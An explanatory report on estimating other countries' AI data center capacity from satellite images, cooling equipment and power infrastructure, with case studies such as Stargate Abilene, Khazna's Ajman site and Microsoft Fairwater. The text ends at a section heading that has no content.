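# Monitoring rival AI data centers by satellite and energy footprint

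## What it means to watch another country's AI data centers from outside

Monitoring AI data centers from outside means estimating, without the owner's help, how much AI computing equipment a country has and what it is used for. An AI data center is a building or cluster of buildings full of chips designed for training or running AI models. Observers use satellite photographs, thermal images, and the visible parts of the electricity supply, such as substations and gas turbines. Governments care because computing capacity limits which AI systems a country can train and how widely it can run them, and because a rival's account of its capacity may be wrong or missing. Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile launchers by satellite.

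### Stargate Abilene from above

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight data center buildings. Crusoe develops the site, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The research organization Epoch AI tracks the campus in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), a dated log of what its analysts saw and how they interpreted it.

Land clearing began at the end of May 2024. In an image from 26 September 2025, the analysts could see that the buildings were at different stages of completion. Building 1 had its shell and outdoor equipment, and many cars were neatly parked beside it. Trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Five gas turbines were in place and five more were under construction. Building 3 had some of its chillers, the refrigeration units that carry heat out of a building, and Building 4 had a roof. A 200-megawatt (MW) substation, where the site takes in power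 from the grid, was finished, but a larger one was not.

Epoch AI estimated that Building 1 became fully operational on about that same day, but the image was only part of the evidence because it could not show the chips inside. Epoch AI also relied on Crusoe's announcement that the first phase was live and that Oracle had begun delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June. The analysts thought three months was long enough to fill the building.

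A data center building can also look finished from outside before it is operating. On 24 March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete, though fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. A month later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at the site, the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI dated the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026), from Cleanview, a market-research firm that also uses satellite images, still described them as offline in June, based on a Crusoe press release.

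Epoch AI now credits the campus with 824 MW for its computing equipment. The latest high-resolution picture in its log dates from late July, when Buildings 5 to 8 had roofs and no confirmed activity, and those four buildings make up half of the 824 MW. For two of them the evidence of operation is a remark on Oracle's earnings call in September. For the other two it is an analogy: Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September, so Epoch AI allowed it the same seven months. (The log elsewhere has Building 3 starting in late May, which would make it eight months, and would move the last two buildings from early to late November.)

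None of this makes the estimate bad. But Abilene is an American site whose owners talk to investors and file permits, and much of what is called satellite observation there comes from reading those statements and filings. Someone monitoring a rival state's data centers has fewer such sources.

### Why AI computing leaves a physical footprint

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes a very large amount of arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI's Grok 4 would have taken around 400,000 years to train on a 2024 iPad Pro. The computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers split the work among huge numbers of chips, and engineers pack the chips close together so they can exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that takes up about half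 a square metre of floor, holds 72 AI chips. Its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, while a rack in an ordinary data center uses around 10 kilowatts.

Practically all of that electricity ends up as heat. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, carries the heat out of the rack and passes it to water, which takes it out of the computer rooms. In some designs, an air-cooled chiller then uses rows of fans to draw outside air over refrigerant coils. In others, a water-cooled chiller transfers the heat to a second loop of water, which flows to a cooling tower and releases the heat by partly evaporating. In both cases the last piece of equipment needs open air, so it stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it.

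The electricity supply adds to the footprint. Nearly every large site has a substation, and most have rows of backup diesel generators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling units, generators and a substation. The sites are also big. Abilene covers 875 acres, or 3.5 square kilometres, and had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. Epoch AI concludes that the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project is poor because a data center project of this kind is much harder to keep secret.

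That conclusion has exceptions. Amazon's standard cloud building has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips, although Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as racks grow denser. An operator could also discharge warm water into a river, a practice that American law regulates.

In a large country, national electricity statistics are a weak substitute for looking at individual sites. Epoch AI projected that American AI data centers would need a total of 20 to 30 gigawatts (GW) by late 2027. Since 30 GW is about 2.5% of China's power generation, even a build-up that large there might be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth in demand.

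### Measuring a site

Reports on data centers use "power" for two quantities. IT power is the electrical power the computing equipment can draw. Facility power is IT power plus what cooling, power conversion and lighting draw. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 elsewhere, unless it has better evidence. At Abilene, its analysts had six estimates of facility power, between 139 and 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. With 103 MW of IT power per building, the peak PUE is about 1.43. Reports can therefore correctly list Abilene as a 1.2 GW campus, using facility power, or an 824 MW campus, using IT power.

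Both quantities are capacities, which a site rarely uses in full. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Analysts measure a site's computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak performance. They add up the peak 8-bit operations per second of all the chips on the site and divide by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Abilene's estimated 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second is a little over a million H100e.

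The chips may be used for training, which builds a model, or inference, which runs a finished model to answer users. Many sites do both, and an operator can divide one campus among several jobs and customers.

The five largest sites in Epoch AI's table at the end of November 2026 were all American:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Computing power (thousand H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 |
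| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 |

The 99 sites in the table have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

New Carlisle has a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing power, probably because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips at New Carlisle, while Oracle uses Nvidia chips at Abilene. An observer who knew only the megawatts would have wrongly concluded that New Carlisle had more computing power.

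The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, 300 MW less than in the table a few weeks later. The figures are estimates, too, and Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

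### National technical means

Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for a state's own tools for observing other states without their help. The term entered arms control with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the American-Soviet negotiations that first capped the two countries' missile launchers. Satellites were the main component, but the treaties never defined the term. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age*, by Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, describes the vagueness as intentional, because it left the parties free to choose their methods, even as the agreements prohibited interference with those methods. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, written for the US Congress in 2011, lists reconnaissance satellites, radar installations and electronic surveillance, and says both countries would run these systems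 even without a treaty, for the basic intelligence they provide.

The second SALT agreement is the clearest example of how far monitoring from outside can go without inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) recounts that both countries nevertheless observed its provisions until 1986 without on-site inspections, relying on satellite imagery, human sources and intercepted signals.

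Arms controllers distinguish monitoring, which collects facts about what another state has and does, from verification, which judges whether those facts amount to compliance with an agreement. The Congressional Research Service calls that judgment essentially political because leaders must decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it is serious enough to act on. Analysts rely heavily on the treaty text, which specifies what to look for and sets a number to compare with their count.

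No treaty now sets such a number for AI computing, so all outside observation of Abilene, or of a campus in China, is monitoring rather than verification. Writers on data centers often use "verification" more loosely, to mean checking a company's announcements against pictures. This check is useful, but it can't show that the company has broken a promise to another state, because the company has made no such promise.

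### Who is watching

Intelligence agencies presumably watch other countries' AI data centers most closely, but their methods are secret. Outsiders' knowledge of how this monitoring is done therefore comes from three groups that work openly.

The first group sells satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor as common suppliers, with prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The European Space Agency provides free images at a coarser ten metres per pixel, which is sharp enough to show land clearing.

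Market analysts buy such pictures and sell their conclusions to investors and energy traders. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells clients a model of the world's data centers. SynMax flew drones with thermal cameras over Abilene in 2025, found the cooling equipment warm, and called this "definitive evidence" of live AI work on a particular model of Nvidia chip. Warm cooling equipment is good evidence that machines inside are drawing power, but it doesn't support the rest of the claim, because analysts can't tell from the heat which chips produced it or what they were computing.

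Non-profits publish their findings for anyone to use. The Federation of American Scientists, founded by atomic scientists in 1945, is best known for its public estimates of nuclear arsenals and has begun to apply the same image analysis to data centers. Epoch AI's record of individual sites is the largest open one used in this report. Epoch AI estimates that the record covers only 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

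Ulrich and colleagues judge that governments are far better able than any of these groups to discover what another state wants hidden. Any government can buy the same pictures and hire people to interpret them, so a state can do at least as much as the public record shows. This applies only to technique, however, because much of the success at Abilene came from American permits and earnings calls. Public findings elsewhere are less complete. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), on a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia, can identify ByteDance, TikTok's owner, only as the possible owner and user of the chips.

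### From a site to its purpose

An outside observer identifies a site, then infers its capacity, activity, computing power and purpose, in that order. Each conclusion depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake affects all the later ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers another campus in Inner Mongolia that illustrates this sequence.

Analysts first have to find the site and recognize it as an AI data center. At Horinger, two of the three building zones have cooling on the scale that AI work needs and the third does not, so analysts have to judge even where the site's boundary lies. They then use the size and number of the cooling units to estimate capacity, which comes to 170 MW of IT power in the buildings they count as running. If the usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 either way, holds, the true figure is probably between about 120 and 240 MW.

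The analysts determined separately whether the buildings were running at all, using small signs such as smears of color over spinning fans and cars parked out front. To convert megawatts into computing power, they then had to assume which Huawei chips fill the racks and how full the racks are. They estimated 81,000 H100e. At Abilene's ratio of computing power to IT power, the same 170 MW would have given about 210,000 H100e.

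Satellite images are least helpful for determining what a data center is used for. The same racks can train a new model or run an existing one, for the owner or for a tenant, and the building looks the same in each case. Some of the policies that monitoring is meant to support depend on knowing this use. One is mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposed deterrence regime in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

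## Finding sites and following their construction from satellite images

Analysts usually learn of a data center from other sources before they look for it in satellite images. Epoch AI's analysts start with company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases. They first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times, and Stargate Abilene was already on their older list of chip clusters. When they know only the county or city, they search satellite images for the exact location.

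The analysts found the Mississippi sites after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County. They looked over the county in Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. Some buildings there could have been data centers, and they matched an Amazon data center the analysts had already identified in Indiana. The method worked because the analysts had a small area to search and knew what Amazon's buildings look like. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

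The analysts follow new construction using free images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel is ten metres wide. A building of 100,000 square metres fills about a thousand pixels, and the satellites pass often enough to show when it goes up. The images are too coarse to show equipment such as the cooling fans at Google's data center in Omaha, which are 5.5 metres across, about half the width of a pixel. So once the analysts have the location, they buy sharper images or pay for a satellite to photograph the site again. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars.

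If the images don't reveal the site, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for documents, and often finds a more precise address in a permit. American developers normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications can include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. A rival state may not publish such documents.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, an AI data center looks like many warehouses, a large building with a flat, often white roof. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that even the main hall of xAI's first Colossus data center, in Memphis, might not be recognizable on its own. Analysts therefore have to look around the building for the combination already described: cooling units, backup generators and a substation. If they see only trucks and loading areas, the building is probably a warehouse.

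All three are recognizable in images of 50 centimetres per pixel or finer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but some details require finer images. Cooling towers are the easiest cooling units to recognize, because each has a few large round fan openings. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with grids of much smaller fans that are generally distinct only in images finer than 30 centimetres per pixel. Analysts need that detail to count the fans and estimate the site's electrical capacity.

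Backup generators are long, narrow boxes in evenly spaced rows along the building. Analysts distinguish them from chillers by their lack of fans on top, and may confuse the two if an image is too coarse to show small fans. An American substation is an open gray lot with transformers, steel frames and cables, and is visible in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres.

The features vary by country and design. In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building with only the cables emerging, and operators in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put it indoors. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors in every country. A substation next to a data center may also serve another facility. Because of these exceptions, identifying a site requires a combination of features, and someone who has learned from American examples will make more mistakes abroad.

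### The stages of construction

Construction is easier to follow than operation because it changes so much of the ground. The Federation of American Scientists divides it into eight stages:

1. site clearing
2. data hall planning
3. foundation work
4. steel framing
5. roofing
6. cladding, when the outer walls go on
7. installation of ventilation, substations and cooling
8. commissioning, when engineers test the equipment and bring it into service

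Some details of a data center are visible only early in construction. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show where the rows of racks will stand, which an analyst could use to estimate how much equipment the finished hall will hold. This requires an image from the right few months. Archives help because old images are easier to obtain than new ones, but they will have the right image only if a satellite happened to photograph the site on a clear day in that period.

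In a typical entry, for 22 June 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes extensive earthworks, several levelled building pads and structural work on the main buildings, but no completed roofs or signs of active cooling. It concludes that nothing was operating yet, which was consistent with the projected completion in 2028.

Builders sometimes depart from the usual order. At the VNET site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI found a building that had all its chillers but no roof yet. Construction times also vary. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the start of land clearing to November 2021 and the first building to April 2024, a little over 28 months later. Because the range is so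 wide, an image of a half-built site is weak evidence for a completion date unless the analysts have already watched the same developer finish similar buildings.

### Khazna's data center in Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists tested this kind of monitoring on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, had announced 20 halls of 5 MW each on a footprint of 100,000 square metres. The study compared the company's announcements with free images from Sentinel-2 and Google Earth.

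| Date | Khazna's announcements | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | None | Two fenced construction yards and some white storage units |
| 14–15 October 2024 | Ground broken; operation by the third quarter of 2025 | The site's perimeter and a dark line of disturbed earth |
| 16 November 2024 | | The dark line is the beginning of a paved road |
| 3 April 2025 | | Incomplete foundations, with bare ground to the east |
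| 21 April 2025 | "Steel structures" complete | |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, over a dark foundation layer |
| 22 August 2025 | | Steel frame nearing completion; bare foundation at the eastern end |
| 13 November 2025 | | Significant progress on the roof |

The October 2024 claim to have broken ground was accurate, but the claim that the steel structures were complete was almost certainly false. The study relies mainly on the image of 3 April, which was taken 18 days before the announcement, long enough for the site to have changed considerably. The later images are better evidence. Foundation work was still visible at the end of May, and the frame was only nearing completion in late August, four months after Khazna had called it complete. The study suggests that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", or else was being optimistic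 or wanted to signal faster progress than it had made.

In October 2024, Khazna promised completion within 15 months, although most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. By April 2025, it expected to finish the "initial project phase" in December 2026, which was plausible based on the images. Khazna adopted this more realistic date at about the time it was overstating its progress on the steel, so an observer would have been wrong to dismiss everything it said.

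Ajman was an easy case in one respect, because Khazna had announced that it was building there. The image from May 2024, before the announcement, shows the future site as two construction yards near a housing development, with nothing to suggest a data center.

### Predicting which projects will be late

Market analysts apply the same comparison to hundreds of megawatts at a time. SynMax ranks American projects from 0 to 7, updates their progress weekly, and checks a few with thermal cameras on drones, according to its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem*. The Financial Times used SynMax's data to examine projects due for completion in 2026. It found that about 40% were likely to be late and that projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI would miss their deadlines by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI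 data center construction*. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* reports that builders had not yet started on 60% of the projects due the following year.

Four of the companies involved told the Financial Times that their projects were on track. The case of Ajman is a reason to be skeptical of such assurances, but the 40% figure is a forecast and could also be wrong. SynMax can see what stage a building has reached, but to predict a delay it must also assume how long the remaining stages will take. It bases this assumption on benchmarks from IIR Energy, an industry research group, so a developer who builds faster than the benchmark will look late until it finishes. SynMax also sells its findings, including warnings of delay, to clients with a financial stake in whether projects finish on time.

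Another research firm, Sightline Climate, provides some independent support. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that, by Sightline's count, up to 11 GW of the world's capacity due in 2026 had shown no signs of construction. Typical build times are 12 to 18 months, so little of that capacity could have been finished by December. This argument depends much less on benchmarks, because a site where construction hasn't started by February is far from completion on any schedule.

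Some of these methods cannot be used over a rival's territory. An American company can arrange drone flights over Texas, for example, but not over Inner Mongolia.

### Envision's Galaxy campus

The press can quickly turn a data center's planned capacity into a claim about its current capacity, as happened with a campus in Inner Mongolia. On 6 August 2026 Envision (2026), a Chinese green-technology company, announced that it had commissioned its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, which has a supercomputing building of 120,000 square metres. Envision said that at full build-out the building would deliver one million petaFLOPS (10²¹ operations per second) and support up to a million AI chips, and that the campus could grow to more than 2 GW. The next day, China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reported that the world's largest single-site AI computing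 facility was complete and said, in the present tense, that it has the highest capacity of any data center for generating AI output.

Envision had put only the first phase into service, which Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* gives as 120 MW, or 6% of 2 GW. Envision didn't specify the precision behind its design figure of a million petaFLOPS, but if it refers to 8-bit operations, it is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate Abilene.

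Images show farmland and a small village on Envision's site in July 2025 and huge buildings there about 15 months later, according to the news site Lebanon24's summary of an investigation by Al Jazeera's open-source unit. The commercial database Data Center Map, in its entry *Envision Galaxy Campus*, lists construction as scheduled to begin in April 2025, so the images suggest that the main work started later than planned.

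They don't establish how much capacity is in use. According to Lebanon24, Envision handed over the first phase, with nearly 200 MW, to customers in late October. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports that SemiAnalysis researchers visited in September and described a first phase of 120 MW and a plan for 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027. The difference between IT power and facility power could explain part of the gap between 120 and 200 MW, but at a peak PUE of 1.4, 120 MW of IT power would need only 168 MW in total. The 800 MW and 2 GW figures may also describe different stages of the plan.

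SemiAnalysis found that Galaxy's liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share a single water loop, which removes the need for conventional central chiller plants. An analyst who checks a site by counting cooling equipment may therefore find fewer chillers than expected for the number of servers.

Analysts cannot determine a site's power capacity from its area. Al Jazeera's *من حقول زراعية إلى مدينة حوسبة* ("From farm fields to a computing city") used Planet Labs images to measure 12.6 square kilometres of construction at Meta's site in Louisiana. This is almost 14 times the floor space Meta plans to build, because the measured area includes roads, water basins and land that crews are still levelling. Meta has announced a capacity of 5 GW for the site, which no measurement of land could confirm.

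### How much of the world's computing analysts have found

Epoch AI estimates its coverage by comparing the computing power at the sites in its database with the total implied by worldwide AI chip sales. Coverage was about 15% when the database opened in November 2025, a figure quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 16 September 2026 it was 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The 46% estimate mentioned earlier, with its 90% interval of 30% to 79%, dates from 3 December 2026.

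The first figure, roughly 15%, was the share of the world's AI computing that Epoch AI had mapped. Some press reports got this backwards. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, wrote that the 15% came from a "hidden subset" of obscure facilities. The other 85% was missing from Epoch AI's database, though much of it was not hidden in any ordinary sense.

The 46% is a poor guide to how likely a search is to find any particular data center, because Epoch AI chooses which sites to include. It mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, gives priority to the largest, and began with the United States. The rise from 15% to 44% in ten months reflects a larger research effort as well as new buildings, and some of the sites still missing are probably well known to people in the industry. The unmapped share, between 21% and 70%, therefore includes both sites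 that nobody has found and sites that Epoch AI hasn't yet studied, and the published figures don't separate them. This is an important gap for a government trying to judge whether a rival has a large data center it doesn't know about.

### Searching without a tip

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from above. The Federation of American Scientists replies that although the images can't show the chips, analysts can use them to independently verify visible infrastructure and construction progress, and to help make rough estimates of capacity.

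This reply doesn't answer most of the objection, because Heim and Pilz were asking about computing power and the reply is mainly about buildings. They still seem to be right about chip types, since Epoch AI had to assume which Huawei chips were in the racks at Horinger. Their doubt about power is weaker now, at least for sites with visible cooling equipment, which analysts can use to estimate capacity. Actual consumption remains harder to judge. The Ajman case supports the more modest claim that images can show when a company is exaggerating its progress.

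Neither side claims that satellites can find data centers without other information about where to look. The Federation of American Scientists says this may not be feasible even for the largest ones, because their buildings can be too generic to recognize. Cost is one obstacle for private groups. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so imaging the whole country once would cost about $144 million at $15 per square kilometre, the low end of commercial prices. Analysts would then need more images of any areas hidden by cloud. A government with its own satellites can collect the images more easily, but it still has to sort through them.

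Software could in principle do the sorting, for example by using free Sentinel-2 images to flag newly cleared land, then checking the flagged places in sharper images for cooling units, generators and substations. The first step would also flag housing estates, warehouses and factories, and the second would have to handle indoor substations and unfamiliar cooling designs. The Federation of American Scientists notes that developers would need many training images and a specially trained model, and describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual at present". Classified programs may be further ahead, but public evidence can't show whether they are.

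Epoch AI is expanding its use of satellite images partly to find sites that news reports and databases miss, many of them below 100 MW. These smaller sites are the hardest to recognize because an operator can put one inside an existing commercial or industrial building.

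## Estimating a site's electrical capacity from its cooling equipment

Once analysts know that a building is an AI data center, they can estimate its electrical capacity from the cooling equipment outside it. This equipment has to remove heat as fast as the chips produce it, or the operator must slow the chips down or turn some off. Cooling capacity therefore limits how much computing equipment can run at full power, although the operator may be using less.

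The number of cooling units follows a site's computing load more closely than other outdoor equipment does, because builders usually install the units one building at a time, shortly before the chips start work. Operators often build substations for later buildings as well as existing ones, so a substation's capacity gives only a loose upper bound on the current load. At Stargate Abilene in January 2026, the 1 GW substation looked nearly complete while only two buildings, with 206 MW of IT power, were running. Backup generators often match a site's peak power, but Epoch AI finds that the largest sites increasingly have far less backup than that. Gas turbines can be off-site. Those for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis are across the state border in Mississippi.

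Analysts can also estimate a substation's capacity from its size if they can compare it with one of known capacity. At the first Colossus site, in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists inferred that one substation could supply about 150 MW because it was roughly as large as a neighbouring one that the local utility had listed at 150 MW. The utility later gave figures of 150 MW for the first substation, matching the estimate, and 142 MW for its neighbour. The estimate depended on the utility having published a figure for the neighbouring substation.

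### Three kinds of cooling equipment

*Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a primer on cooling systems, describes the largest air-cooled chiller in a Schneider Electric catalogue. It has 18 fans and removes up to 2 MW of heat, using 500 kW of electricity to do so when the outside air is 35°C. The chillers at Abilene have 24 fans each.

A cooling tower removes much more heat because it evaporates water. A large one at a data center removes 7 to 8 MW, and Tesla has installed towers in Texas that remove more than 10 MW each. Their water use can cause trouble with permits and neighbours.

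The third kind blows air over coils, as a chiller does, but does not refrigerate or evaporate the water. Epoch AI calls these units air-cooled condensers, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe similar equipment as dry coolers. The largest dry coolers remove up to 2 MW of heat and need more than 20 fans. Some air-cooled condensers have much bigger fans, so they are easy to mistake for cooling towers.

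| Equipment | Appearance from above | Approximate heat removal |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Box with a grid of small fans | Up to 2 MW per unit |
| Cooling tower | Block with a few large round fan openings | 7 to 8 MW for a large unit, sometimes much more |
| Air-cooled condenser or dry cooler | Array of fans, sometimes as large as those on cooling towers | Up to 2 MW for a dry cooler with more than 20 fans |

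### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's analysts built their cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. For an air-cooled chiller, the model estimates capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate model, and across the different types of equipment the analysts also use the diameter of the fans and the floor space of the unit. They then apply two formulas:

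IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lights produce inside the building. Because of this heat, the cooling equipment must be able to remove somewhat more heat than the computers alone produce. But it doesn't need capacity equal to the whole facility's power, because much of that power runs the cooling equipment. The overhead is therefore more than 1 and less than the peak PUE.

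As a rule of thumb, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that cooling accounts for 60 to 80% of the electricity a data center uses for anything other than computing. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the non-computing load is 0.4 watts for each watt of IT power, and 0.08 to 0.16 watts of that is not for cooling. If all of this non-cooling power becomes heat inside the building, the cooling system must remove about 1.1 watts of heat for each watt of IT power.

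Suppose a building has 60 air-cooled chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat, for a total of 120 MW. Dividing by 1.1 gives 109 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by 1.4 gives about 153 MW of facility power. An error in the overhead would change the IT power estimate by only a few percent, so most of the uncertainty comes from the capacity of each chiller.

For cooling towers, the capacity estimate depends heavily on how accurately analysts can measure the fans. Airflow is proportional to the cube of a fan's diameter, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, a one-pixel error in measuring a 5.5-metre fan is about 5% of its diameter, but it changes the calculated airflow by about 17%.

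### Checking the model at Google Omaha

One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. From these measurements, Epoch AI's model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. Analysts can check this figure against a permit document for the site, which lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute.

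Engineers convert water flow into heat using the "cooling tower ton", which corresponds to 3 gallons a minute and 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The model's estimate is within 1% of this. But the permit gives a flow of water, and converting it to heat assumes that the tower cools the water by a standard 10°F (5.6°C). The agreement is therefore good evidence that the model can estimate the size of a cooling tower from above, but it provides little information about how much computing equipment the tower serves.

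The difference matters at Omaha, where Epoch AI credits each building with only 79 MW of IT power. Google's default peak PUE is 1.2, and the cooling overhead can't be larger than that, so by the formula, 210.5 MW of cooling would support at least 175 MW of IT power, more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

Its entry for the site gives no reason for the gap. The towers are unlikely to be cooling the other buildings, because Buildings 2 and 3 have their own. Google may have installed spare towers, or may run them in conditions where they remove much less heat than their nominal rating. Some support for these explanations comes from another Google campus, where Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 28 cooling tower cells, each with its own fan, serving about 200 MW of computing equipment. That is about 7 MW of IT power per cell, compared with 5.6 MW per fan at Omaha. If the fans are similar in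 size, Google generally installs at most about half the computing equipment that its towers could nominally cool. An analyst who didn't know this would overestimate the electrical capacity of its sites.

### How large the errors are

The product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be between half and twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on the conditions in which it runs. For example, a chiller removes more heat when the outside air is cold. Faster fans also remove more heat, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that analysts can't tell the fans' speed from a satellite image.

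Epoch AI reports much smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where its analysts learned the true cooling capacity, the estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, the analysts compared the model's predictions with a different reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, and the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value.

The model may be less accurate on a new site than it was in these results. The largest errors were bigger before the analysts tuned the model, using both theoretical considerations and the same reference data. Fitting a model to known cases reduces its errors on those cases, whether or not it improves predictions for others. Some of the reference values are also estimates and could be wrong.

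Epoch AI's general error margin, a factor of 1.4, is a better guide for a new site, though Epoch AI expects one in five estimates to be off by more than that.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for the first Colossus site range from roughly 200 to 500 MW, and calls this consistent with the published capacity of 300 MW. The range is so wide that it would also have been consistent with a published capacity of 250 or 450 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now puts the site's IT power at 340 MW, using company disclosures and regulatory filings as well as the cooling model.

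### The mistake at Microsoft Fairwater

Epoch AI's worst published error came from misidentifying equipment. Its analysts applied the cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which they recognized was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the supposed cooling towers were air-cooled condensers.

Fairwater has 172 fans, each twenty feet (about 6 metres) across, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure*. They are slightly larger than the tower fans at Omaha, so the mistake was easy to make. But Fairwater's water circulates in a closed loop, and the fans cool it by blowing air over metal fins, without evaporation.

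Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 MW, about a quarter of the mistaken 1.5 GW estimate. If all 172 fans serve that building, each supports about 2 MW of computing equipment. The mistaken estimate would have required almost 9 MW per fan.

The usual error figures don't cover this kind of mistake, because they assume the analyst identified the equipment correctly. Here, the size of the building revealed the error. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes three buildings with a combined 1.2 million square feet of space, about 111,000 square metres. An analyst can't determine a building's capacity from its floor area, but can use it to recognise an estimate that is far too high. A smaller mistake, such as an estimate of 600 MW, might have looked plausible.

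Fairwater has been difficult to estimate in other ways. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for four buildings by late 2027, or nearly 1 GW each, and warned that these figures were more speculative than its others. The current projection is 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028, across 11 buildings. Microsoft has since changed its plans, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean Epoch AI misread the images. But the first building's 369 MW is well below what Epoch AI expected.

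The cooling model failed most badly at Fairwater, but analysts could use documents there instead. Epoch AI's current estimate for the site draws on satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and information about chips. It doesn't list the cooling model as a source for Fairwater, although it does for Abilene and both Colossus sites.

### Buildings with no visible cooling units

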